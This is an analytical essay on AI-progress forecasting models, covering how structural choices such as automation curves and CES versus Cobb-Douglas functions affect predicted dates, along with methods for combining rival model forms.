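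*AI and jobs* points out that estimates from past automation also lump together many kinds of capital, from buildings to software, and so reveal little about AI in particular. An estimate for a whole economy can differ from the one for a firm or industry. The earlier objection to CES functions applies here too, since they keep σ fixed while people reorganise their work. Epoch AI accepts that GATE's constant ρ is a simplification.

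Economists have had to assume a value for the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models developing economies, found no direct estimates for Latin America and tried values from 0.8 to 1.6, on both sides of the threshold of 1. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) sets the elasticity at 2. At that value, more AI raises wages but reduces labour's share of income. If the elasticity were above about 3, wages would fall. These elasticities describe AI and workers competing for the same tasks, so they are not comparable with a σ of 0.3 between tasks. Even when σ between tasks is low, AI and workers can be perfect substitutes within each task.

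### The case for slow growth and the case for fast

Economists who expect slow growth can point out that their models explain why electricity, engines and computers transformed work without permanently raising the growth rate. Anyone who predicts explosive growth has to say why AI will be different. AI's ability to do more tasks is not enough of a reason, because a weak-link model already allows for that and still gives modest gains until few essential human tasks are left or automation becomes much faster than it has ever been.

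Those who expect fast growth reply that bottlenecks are a poor reason to be confident that growth will stay slow. Potlogea and Ho added bottlenecks to a standard model and found that these restrained growth much less than expected. They can't see how anyone could put the chance of 30% growth this century below 1%, and they are equally critical of putting it above 99%.

GATE's investment forecast is a reason not to take the model literally. It implies that the best level of spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, which is about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Assuming that investors are uncertain and that developers capture only part of the benefits lowers the figure to about 15% of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest that fear of regulation or the cost of robots might explain more of the gap, or that investors can see something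 important that the model lacks, but they could not say which.

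## How often do forecasters change the structure of their models?

GATE's three optional assumptions change how the model works as well as what numbers go into it. Most well-known AI forecasting models have options like these, but usually for only one part of the model.

| Model | Main numbers that vary | Equations that stay fixed | Rival structures the modellers published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | computing power needed to train human-level AI, pace of software progress | AI arrives once effective compute reaches the requirement | six ways of deriving the requirement from biology, weighted together |
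| Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | training requirement, gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks | semi-endogenous research equation | the AI Futures Project mentions none |
| GATE | elasticity between tasks, compute needed for full automation | tasks are complements, full automation always comes | three optional assumptions that slow growth |
| AI 2027 models | doubling time, horizon a superhuman coder needs | software progress never gets harder (timelines), compute never grows (takeoff) | three growth curves, and a second timelines model |
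| AI Futures Model, 33 parameters | most parameters, including how fast doublings shrink | CES function for labour and compute, logistic curve for coding automation | since August 2026, three ways of dating the Automated Coder |
| Kwa's model, 8 parameters | returns to research, speed of automation, weight of labour | Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute, logistic curve for automation | none, though the model is itself a rival to the one above |
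| METR's trend | doubling time | exponential growth in calendar time | linear, hyperbolic and S-shaped trends, for comparison |

The AI 2027 models, the AI Futures Model, and Kwa's model draw their uncertain numbers at random in Monte Carlo simulations. Kwa gives ranges for five quantities and draws each independently, but uses only one path for staff growth and one for compute. GATE's users set the numbers themselves.

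Biological Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median estimate of 2050 for when companies could train an AI comparable to the human brain. It estimated the computation needed for training in six ways, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime to the computation in all of evolution. The AI Futures Project explains that Davidson's model and GATE estimate this requirement in the same way, then add the effect of AI on AI research. Its account of Davidson's model mentions no alternative versions, but the account is short, so this is only weak evidence that he ran none.

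Forecasters sometimes vary the structure of their models as well as the numbers, but they tend to vary the parts that people already argue about. The AI 2027 timelines model drew its growth curve at random in every simulation, as critics of fixed structures ask forecasters to do. But every simulation also assumed that software progress never gets harder.

The count of structural changes also depends on how each modeller wrote the equations. In the AI Futures Model, the substitution parameter ρ between labour and compute has a median of −0.15 and a plausible range that includes 0. METR's Thomas Kwa fixes ρ at 0 in his model, so changing it would count as a structural change there but only as a parameter change in the AI Futures Model.

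### One published structure for AI risk

For a 2023 essay entered in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a writer who had taught modelling in health economics searched the EA Forum, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum for formal models of AI risk. The writer found many ways of estimating parameters, including expert surveys, prediction markets and Biological Anchors, but only one published model structure. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model divides the path to AI catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities.

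Multiplying the probabilities of the six steps lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe, because all six have to go wrong. Nate Soares, another writer on AI risk, had suggested reversing the structure, so that catastrophe is the default and several things have to go right to prevent it. He gave no probabilities, but the reversal can change the estimate a lot. For example, if each of six steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance, the risk is 26%, but if safety needs six successes with an 80% chance each, the risk is 74%.

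The essay's own example added timing to Carlsmith's structure, which covers whether each step happens but not whether something else happens first. In the new version, each run ends at the first of three events: an out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, or a complete solution to *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The author ran the model thousands of times with dates from a survey of the AI-risk community, and held the probability of each step at its survey average so that sampling the probabilities could not explain the result. The estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

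The risk fell because the respondents disagreed about dates. Their median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060, so a model that used only the medians would always put catastrophe a few years before the solution. But about 20% of the responses put the solution first. The new structure could give those responses some weight only because the author also sampled the dates.

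Much of the probability missing from the lower figure moved to other disasters, such as a nuclear war that happens before AI can cause a catastrophe, so people would not be a third safer if that figure were right. The model also assumes that a single breakthrough would reduce the risk to zero. The author thought it was better suited than Carlsmith's model to a question with a deadline, but not better in general, and worse in some respects. For example, unlike Carlsmith's, it has to assume that time is what limits alignment research.

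The review's count of one applies to models of catastrophe on three forums, and is little evidence about forecasts of AI progress. GATE, the AI 2027 models, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model have appeared since then, so forecasters of AI progress now have several structures to compare. None of the four estimates the probability of a catastrophe, so they don't fill the gap the essay identified.

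### Five years from one rebuild

The switch from the AI 2027 timelines model to the AI Futures Model is close to a natural experiment, because the same group forecast the same milestone, the superhuman coder, in April and December 2025. The group then estimated how much each change had contributed. With Lifland's median parameters and an accelerating trend, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031.

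| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year | numbers, with 0.6 years due to slower measured progress |
| Smaller effect of early AI on research | about 2 years | an equation, an interpolation method and a bug |
| Compute for experiments becomes an input | about 1 year | equation |
| Slower growth of the leading company's compute and staff | about 1 year | numbers |

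The AI Futures Project says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did. The table supports this, since modelling accounts for about three of the five years and slower measured progress for 0.6 of a year. But part of the two-year item was a programming error, which is neither a structural choice nor a parameter.

The rest of that item came partly from how the old model interpolated the research speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. In that model, an AI halfway there, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provided half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. If the final speed-up were 16-fold, an AI halfway there would make research four times as fast. The new model gives these early systems a smaller speed-up.

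The other part was the unnoticed assumption that software progress does not get harder. If software efficiency normally triples each year and AI permanently doubles research effort, efficiency in the old model grows ninefold a year. After five years it is 243 times what it would have been without AI. In Jones's equation, with a β of 0.5 and human research effort growing just fast enough to sustain the normal tripling, it is about 3.7 times as high after five years. The advantage never exceeds fourfold, because each further improvement needs more research.

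In this experiment, several changes happened together and their effects interact, so the share credited to each depends on the order in which they are made. The total delay also depends on which old version is the baseline. With an exponential trend, the AI 2027 model gave September 2028, which reduces the delay to three and a quarter years. The second AI 2027 model, which estimated how long AI would take to get from high benchmark scores to a superhuman coder, had a median of December 2028.

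The forecasters' personal views also changed before they published the new model. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost everything people can, was 2028 in April 2025, the end of 2029 in August and 2030 in November. He mentioned a conversation with another forecaster in August, and slower progress than in the scenario in November. By January 2026 his median was December 2030. Lifland had always predicted a later date for the superhuman coder than the models did. His personal median in April 2025 was 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found.

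New data can also move a forecast more than a change to the model's structure does. Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, keeping the same equations but updating the settings for faster growth in compute and software gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier.

### The revisions of 2026

In 2026 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times. The first revision used no new equations, the second changed the main model, and the third added several simpler models alongside it.

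| Revision | Structure | Parameters | New evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | unchanged | revised | yes | Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier |
| August | three ways of dating the Automated Coder, explicit training runs | faster progress in research taste | surveys of coding speed, a test of research taste | slightly earlier dates, somewhat slower takeoff from the training-run change |
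| November | main model unchanged, simpler models beside it | existing ranges, filtered to match the evidence | METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic | AI that surpasses human researchers likely in 2027 |

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. All the stated reasons were new data or new parameter estimates.

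In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, the 21 months that the scenario allowed for full coding automation become 28, which gives a date of mid-2027. Stretching the dates this way uses almost no equations, but it still makes a structural assumption, because it keeps the shape of the scenario's curve, including the acceleration that other forecasters dispute.

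#### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

By August, the AI Futures Project considered its reliance on time horizons a serious weakness, because of the disputes over the required horizon and the trend's acceleration. It therefore added two other ways of estimating how capable the AI would have to be. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the other, which the group prefers, *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

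A simplified version assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift at the Automated Coder milestone at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Raising the required uplift to 32, the full model's median, adds only three or four months. The present uplift matters more, since lowering it to 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, would lengthen the wait to about 44 months.

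Each forecaster weights the three methods, and the model combines the methods' results. The methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo said he had guessed the parameters before seeing the results. The agreement is still weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models, because the methods share most of the AI Futures Model's equations and the same people chose the numbers. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

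The other structural change in August was to how the model handles takeoff. In the old version, a company benefited from better software immediately, but the new one simulates the training run needed to put the improvement into a new AI. This adds a version of the delay in Ord's argument about generation times, and it made very fast takeoffs less likely.

#### A result the model had nearly ruled out

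In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the past pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, they had forecast that a speed-up this large by November was very unlikely. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance below 4%.

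The forecasters kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. The remaining runs had a median of February 2027 for a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the median later, because it ruled out many of the runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

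Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler models, which used different evidence:

- A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty about the parameters.
- Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027.
- An exponential fitted to researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028.

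Allowing for parameter uncertainty in the first model changed its date by two months. The different methods, including the filtered model, gave dates up to about 16 months apart. All of the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

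The evidence clearly caused the November revision, but what was wrong with the August forecast is less clear. Lifland and colleagues considered both parameter changes and modelling changes, and reached no strong conclusion. Filtering cannot resolve this, because it only selects among histories that the model's equations can produce. If an equation is wrong, the remaining runs may match the present pace for the wrong reason and later diverge from events.

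### Why the numbers get more attention

Anyone can change a number on the AI Futures Model's website in seconds, but changing an equation takes more work because it often changes which other numbers someone has to estimate. For example, the part of the model that predicts coding uplift needs the present uplift, how widely coding tasks differ in difficulty, and how capable an AI must be to do all of them. The older method estimated this required capability from time horizons. To use uplift instead, the AI Futures Project had to estimate how fast uplift is growing now and work backwards to the required capability. Implementing and documenting such changes took time, which was one reason the project's second-quarter update did not appear until mid-August.

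The work required is a good explanation for why a group rarely rebuilds a model with 33 parameters, but it explains the shortage of simple competing models less well. METR's Kwa built and wrote up his model in about 15 hours, and Lifland and colleagues published their November alternatives within a week of METR's report.

Equations are also harder to sample than numbers. A forecaster unsure whether a doubling takes four months or seven can sample values in between, but there is no equally obvious way to sample between an exponential and a sudden jump. When Kokotajlo explained why METR's trend made him nervous, he asked whether it was exponential or superexponential, and whether he should instead give new AI methods some chance each year of changing the slope. The forecaster has to think of each possibility, write it as an equation and decide how much weight to give it.

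The usual tools reinforce this difference. A standard sensitivity analysis shows how the answer changes as each number changes, but it keeps the equations fixed, as do most Monte Carlo simulations. Kwa ran a sensitivity analysis on his parameters. He also lists seven structural differences between his model and the AI Futures Model, but he made all seven changes together. One makes the forecast date earlier and the other six make it later, so large effects could cancel out and leave the two models with similar forecasts. Testing the changes one at a time would show whether this happens.

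Modellers can make little use of past data in choosing among the alternatives. Kwa wanted to test his model on the years before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about the automation of AI research, and there was hardly any before 2025. A modeller who built a rival structure would have the same problem and could not easily show that it was better.

Habit probably matters too. The contest essay reported its author's observation that people learning to build health-economic models scrutinised the parameters closely and overlooked the structure. It also faulted writers on AI risk for often giving a probability while only hinting at the model behind it, which leaves others no structure to criticise.

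Even a modeller who wants to vary the structure can miss an assumption that has no parameter. The AI 2027 timelines model, for example, had no parameter for diminishing returns to research, although the takeoff model published alongside it did.

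## Are these choices really hidden, and are they really subjective?

Critics sometimes object that AI forecasts depend on subjective choices hidden in their equations. Being subjective and being hidden are separate problems, since a forecaster can guess at an equation and say so on the first page, or use a well-supported equation that appears only in the code.

### How visible the equations are

Some models let readers change the equation. The AI Futures Model assumes by default that the time horizon grows superexponentially, and the AI Futures Project tells readers who disagree that they can select an exponential trend or an even slower one. The default isn't hidden, but it still shapes the group's published forecasts.

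Other forecasters state an assumption and mostly keep it fixed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing power, not research labour, limits progress in software. The paper describes this assumption as plausible and says it simplifies the model. It warns that the assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, so the model would become inaccurate if one began. An appendix considers adding a term for human researchers.

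An equation can also be in the code but missing from the write-up. Lifland updated the timelines model behind *AI 2027* in May 2025, and Lifland and Jurkovic note in their write-up that an appendix describes the changes. titotal found equations in the new version for the supply of researchers and the stock of past research, but the appendix did not list or explain most of them. Anyone could find them by reading the code, but few readers of a forecast do that.

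titotal found the opposite problem in the other *AI 2027* timelines model, which starts from benchmark scores. The write-up fits a logistic curve to AI systems' scores on a set of research tasks, to estimate when AI will match the best humans. The code ignores this curve and draws the date from a range that each forecaster chose. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the range in one of the write-up's tables. Lifland said that the curve had informed the ranges. Still, a reader who saw only the graph would have thought that an equation produced the dates, when they came largely from judgement.

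The hardest assumptions to find are those the modellers haven't noticed themselves, such as the *AI 2027* timelines model's assumption that software never gets harder to improve.

An equation isn't hidden if readers can switch it or the write-up states it openly. An equation that appears only in the code is partly hidden. The unnoticed assumption is the clearest case of a hidden choice, although nobody meant to conceal anything.

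Readers can also see an equation and miss what it implies. The *AI 2027* write-up said plainly that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last. A critic on LessWrong complained that the resulting asymptote, which strongly influenced the median date, appeared only in a table. Lifland agreed that it should be more prominent, and the updated appendix analyses how much the acceleration matters.

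In the forecasters' defence, they published enough for critics to find all these problems, which is much more than a forecaster reveals by giving only a date. The AI Futures Project argues that a model makes explicit what would otherwise stay in the forecaster's head.

### The argument that equations carry judgement

The charge of subjectivity rests on three premises:

1. The data do not determine which equation to use.
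2. Theory does not determine it either.
3. The forecast depends on which equation the modeller uses.

If all three premises are true, the forecast partly reflects the modeller's judgement. The logic is sound, but the premises may be true of only some equations.

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model is a good test because it is short and he gives reasons for most of its equations. In his note for METR, he explains that he based it on the AI Futures Model but wanted something simpler and deliberately conservative. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, L the number of human researchers, C computing power and f the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The model is then

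dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^a × C^b × A^(1−β)

f = 1/(1 + (H/(CA))^v)

The first equation is Jones's research equation with computing power added. The exponents a and b set how much extra labour and extra compute contribute, and β means the same as before. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do. When f is 0.5, each of those tasks gets twice as many people as it would without AI, and when f is 0.99, each gets 100 times as many.

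The second equation is a logistic curve in the logarithm of effective compute, CA. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads after that. Together the equations form a loop. Better software automates more tasks, which frees people to improve the software faster.

Kwa assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of research tasks in January 2026, when software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. In the model, going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. The exponents a and b add up to between 0.8 and 1, labour accounts for 12–35% of that sum, and β is between 0.3 and 1. Physical computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

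Kwa calls these assumptions "basically educated guesses", taken from other models and from asking around. So the numbers also depend on judgement, though readers can see a range for most of them. Using the midpoint of every range gives 99% automation around the start of 2033, close to his median of 2032.

### Kwa's reasons

Kwa's reasons for his main choices are of several kinds.

| Choice | Reason | Kind of reason |
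|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve for automation | simplest way to turn any number into a fraction | convenience |
| Logistic curve for automation | each step of progress should automate a constant share of the remaining work | theory |
| Cobb-Douglas for labour and compute | their ratio changes only 10- to 100-fold, so the choice has little effect | convenience |
| No substitution between tasks | the AI Futures Model allows only a little | caution |
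| AI never does quite all the work | avoids relying on full automation | caution |
| Automated tasks never hold up research | AI does them faster than people, or many at once | theory |
| No use of time horizons | too poorly defined to pin down how fast their growth accelerates | weak evidence |

None of the equations was chosen because data favoured it over a rival. The only reason given that concerns evidence is for leaving something out.

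Which choice is cautious also depends on what the forecaster is worried about. Kwa's cautious choices all make the forecast date later, which suits someone who wants to avoid a false alarm. For someone who has to prepare for very capable AI, the cautious choice would be to include anything that might make it arrive sooner.

Kwa's choice to rule out substitution between tasks matters only moderately. At 99% automation, human labour counts 100 times as much as it would without AI. With the AI Futures Model's ρ of −2 between tasks, it would count up to 1,000 times as much. But labour has a small exponent in his model, about 0.21 at the midpoints, so this tenfold difference makes research only about 1.6 times as fast.

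### Infinite compute and ordinary compute

The AI Futures Model combines labour and compute with a CES function instead of Cobb-Douglas. Kwa asked Lifland why, since the group's range for ρ includes Cobb-Douglas. Kwa recalls Lifland answering that Cobb-Douglas implies infinite compute would give infinite progress even with fixed labour, which Lifland finds implausible.

Kwa isn't so sure. He thinks developers with infinite compute might need only days or weeks to reach superintelligence, a speed-up of 100 to 1,000 times. After that, they might need only months to develop algorithms that would take people billions of years with today's compute.

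This dispute concerns a theoretical limit that no forecast reaches, and the choice matters little over the period Kwa forecasts. With his midpoints, compute grows about 260-fold by the start of 2033 and human labour per remaining task grows about 730-fold, so their ratio changes less than threefold. Replacing Cobb-Douglas with a ρ of −0.15 would lower research effort at that date by less than 2%, and even a ρ of −0.4 would lower it by less than 4%.

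The difference grows if labour outpaces compute by much more. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays fixed, using the midpoint weight of 0.765 on compute.

| Increase in labour | Cobb-Douglas | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 1 million-fold | 26 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Lifland accepts that Cobb-Douglas is a reasonable approximation in Kwa's model. He says it would not be in his own, because the AI Futures Model allows full automation of coding, after which labour can grow much faster than compute. So the right equation for combining labour and compute depends partly on the equation for automation.

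A forecast of a software intelligence explosion involves ratios near the bottom of the table, where the form of the equation matters most. Forethought's example of a sixfold cap on the speed of software progress shows this.

The same problem arises in forecasts for the whole economy. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* discusses estimates of how much output would rise if the remote workforce grew 1,000-fold. The estimate is 300-fold if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work is 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5.

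The comment's objection is that a CES function fitted to small historical changes isn't designed for a shock this large. If work is even slightly more varied than the function assumes, an elasticity that starts high can fall arbitrarily quickly. For example, remote staff might replace many bank branches, but once those branches are gone, extra remote staff can't replace builders or nurses. Data from before the shock would show only the easy replacements.

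### The last few per cent of tasks

Kwa's logistic curve for automation affects his forecast date much more than Cobb-Douglas does. Other S-shaped curves are just as simple, since they also turn any number into a fraction and need no more parameters. The four curves below all start with 37.5% of tasks automated and rise at the same initial rate. The table shows the factor by which effective compute must grow to reach each level of automation.

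| Curve | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, levelling off at 105% | 82 | 1,100 | 21,000 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 97 | 1,600 | 200,000 |
| Logistic, levelling off at 100% | 98 | 2,200 | 2.1 million |
| Arctangent | 107 | 100,000 | about 10^46 |

These curves would be hard to tell apart using data on only the first three-quarters of the tasks. But with the rest of Kwa's model set to its midpoint values, one curve reaches 99% in 2030, another in 2031, a third around the start of 2033, and a fourth not at all this century.

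For coding, the AI Futures Model uses a logistic curve that levels off at 105%, so that AI can reach 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa finds the 105% somewhat arbitrary. In the table, levelling off at 105% instead of 100% cuts the effective compute needed for 99% automation about 100-fold.

The arctangent is an extreme case because it implies that the last few per cent of tasks are spread over an enormous range of difficulty. Kwa rules it out for a theoretical reason. On his curve, once most tasks are automated, each 17-fold increase in effective compute automates about 63% of the tasks that remain. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has observed that stage of automation. Someone who expects a few tasks to be very hard to automate, as economists who believe in weak links do, could reasonably choose a curve with a longer tail.

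In discussion of the model, Lifland doubted there was enough evidence about how much AI speeds up research to judge whether a logistic curve is reasonable. Kwa agreed with another commenter that the curve's shape is very important and asked for ideas on how to measure it.

So all three premises hold for the automation curve. Early data can't identify its tail, theory offers only a plausible guess about the tail, and the forecast date depends heavily on it. The third premise fails for the choice between Cobb-Douglas and a mildly negative ρ, so Kwa's judgement on that choice barely affects his forecast. A forecast can also rely on judgement without being arbitrary. Kwa's claim about the remaining tasks is specific enough for others to dispute, and later data could show it to be wrong.

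### What agreement between models shows

The best evidence against the charge is that quite different models give similar dates. Kwa used a quarter as many parameters as the AI Futures Model, left out the accelerating time horizon, which critics had blamed for early forecasts, and did not model research taste separately, but he still got 2032. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model had given late 2030 with Lifland's settings, and Lifland moved that to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and possible shortages of data. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings gave 2034 for AGI, and extrapolating AI companies' revenue to $100 trillion a year gave the end of 2031.

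Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it.

Kwa's date holds up under so many changes because it depends mainly on how much effective compute full automation needs and how fast effective compute grows. At the midpoints, 99% automation needs about two million times the effective compute of January 2026. Effective compute was then growing 13-fold a year, and at that constant rate the increase takes just under six years, until late 2031. Removing the feedback loop from his equations, so that automation frees nobody for other work, delays his date by less than a year.

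Models that share those two inputs will therefore tend to agree. Kwa's path for compute follows Epoch AI's estimates in the near term and approximates the AI Futures Model's path after 2030, and he took many of his ranges from other models. His model and the AI Futures Model also both use Jones's research equation and a logistic curve for automation, so comparing them can't test either choice. Newer data moved the date in Davidson's takeoff model about a decade earlier, which shows how much the inputs matter. One reason, according to *Takeoff speeds update*, was evidence that the inputs to AI had grown five times faster than the model assumed.

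The revenue extrapolation adds somewhat more independent support because it uses different data, although it too assumes that exponential growth continues.

Even models that share equations can produce different forecasts. In the AI Futures Project's April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was about four years earlier than Kwa's date for the automation of nearly all AI research.

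Kwa's claim about "any reasonable model" also depends on its exception for cases where progress hits a wall. His examples include growth in compute and labour slowing around 2030, with no new architectures and nothing new worth spending money on. A forecaster who expects a plateau for such reasons therefore doesn't contradict the claim.

His own sensitivity analysis also allows for later dates. The median falls in 2036 or later if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute, and about a tenth of his simulations draw a value that high. Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own overall view was more uncertain than the model's forecast.

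Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* gives a reasoned dissent about a broader milestone, the full automation of remote work. Its author sees only about a 30% chance of this within ten years, and expects AI to become slower and more expensive as tasks involve longer contexts, images and independent action. The author accepts that simply extrapolating revenue growth would predict full automation in that time, but doesn't expect that growth to continue without slowing.

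METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, suggests that the models had erred in the other direction. At the midpoints, Kwa's equations imply that automation would by then speed up software research by a factor of about 1.2, well below the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project calculated from the assessment. The group's own model had also predicted a smaller speedup. The 1.7 estimate is uncertain, but it makes Kwa's claim about 2036 look safer and his median of 2032 look too late. The two models are related and had given roughly the same decade, and both had probably underestimated the same feedback.

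## Can uncertainty about form be built into a forecast?

Kwa's simulations produce dates spread widely around 2032, but they all use the same equations. A forecaster who doubts those equations needs a way to include rival ones in the forecast. Statisticians have several methods for this, and a formula for adding up uncertainty helps explain them.

### Two forms, one forecast

Suppose a forecaster has two equations for AI progress. Under the first, the expected date of some milestone is 2034, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Under the second, it is 2029, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The law of total variance combines them:

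total variance = average variance within the forms + variance between the forms' means

With equal weights, the combined mean is 2031.5. The first term is (2² + 1.5²)/2, or 3.125. Each form's mean is 2.5 years from the combined mean, so the second term is 2.5², or 6.25. The total variance is 9.375, which gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 years. Two-thirds of the variance comes from the choice of form. A forecaster who picks one equation and varies only its parameters leaves out the second term. Draper suggests calculating both terms as a "model uncertainty audit".

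This combined forecast is less certain than either of its parts, even though people often average forecasts to reduce error. Draper points out that averaging shrinks the uncertainty only if every forecast is unbiased, meaning right on average. Two forms whose means are five years apart can't both be unbiased.

The mean and standard deviation can also mislead. If each form gives a bell curve, the combined forecast has one peak near 2029 and another near 2034, and the mean of 2031.5 falls in the dip between them. If one form levels off below the milestone, it gives a date of "never", and the combined forecast has no mean. Suppose the forecaster gives that form a 10% probability and each of the other two 45%. The median moves later by only about eight months, but the 90th percentile moves from 2035 to never.

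### Estimating the shape from data

Nesting, which turns rival forms into different values of one parameter, lets a forecaster estimate the form instead of choosing it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, did this for the output of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used an equation that is roughly

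growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shocks

Here y is world output, s and B set how growth depends on the size of the economy, and δ is a constant that allows for decay. In the earlier notation, r is 1 + B, so without the shocks and δ, growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is positive. The shocks affect later growth, so an epidemic that delays one invention also delays whatever people would have built on it.

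For any set of parameter values, Roodman could calculate the probability of each observation given the one before it. He searched for the values that made the whole series most probable. He then simulated 10,000 futures from 2019, drawing slightly different parameters for each one to reflect the uncertainty in the estimates.

Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means the growth rate doubles with every 3.5-fold increase in output. The median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. Two other selections of the data gave 2041 and 2060. The probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he reads the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests and could either grow enormously or collapse.

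This result shows both the strength and the weakness of nesting. The estimate of B could have been zero or negative, but it was 11 standard errors above zero. However, the tiny probability of avoiding infinity assumes that the equation is right and that one value of B applies to 12,000 years of history. In a note to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his plain-language account of the work, Roodman acknowledges that the simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

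The equation has no ceiling and cannot produce the curves between an exponential and a hyperbola, such as the double exponentials in demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology. It also leaves out natural resources. When Roodman simulated a more detailed economy in which production used up resources, the approaching explosion turned into a collapse.

Sudden changes of pace are also a problem. Roodman fitted the equation to data up to 1700 and used it to forecast 1820, when the industrial revolution was under way. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the forecast. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile of forecasts made the same way, while those since 1990 were low. Without the shocks and the very small δ, a curve with a B of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019. World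 output actually grew by 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman accepts that growth may be best seen as a series of separate accelerations, but adds that this wouldn't rule out another acceleration. He also explains that rival curves need an explicit model of the errors, because any curve fits any data if the error term can absorb whatever is left over. A forecaster therefore has to say how large the errors should be and whether one error should predict the next.

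The comment also describes a problem with averaging forecasts. Expected future output in Roodman's model is infinite, so giving the model even a tiny weight beside a conventional forecast makes the average infinite too. Medians and probabilities don't have this problem.

An earlier hyperbolic forecast has already failed. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population. The curve fit the past well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they probably chose as a joke. But population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

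### Weighting separate equations

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, consider nesting the ideal approach, but note that building the larger equation can take a lot of thought and computation. *Bayesian model averaging* keeps the rival equations separate. It has four steps:

1. List the candidate forms and give each a prior probability.
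2. For each form, calculate how probable the observed data were, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each form, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. These are the weights.
4. Average the forms' forecasts using the weights.

The method assumes that one of the listed forms is right.

Draper applied it to the explosion of the US space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which investigators traced to the failure of a joint sealed with rubber O-rings. The forecast temperature for the launch was 31°F, and none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. Draper compared six equations for the chance that the main O-ring in a joint would erode, and gave each a prior probability of one-sixth.

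| Equation | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F | Weight after the data |
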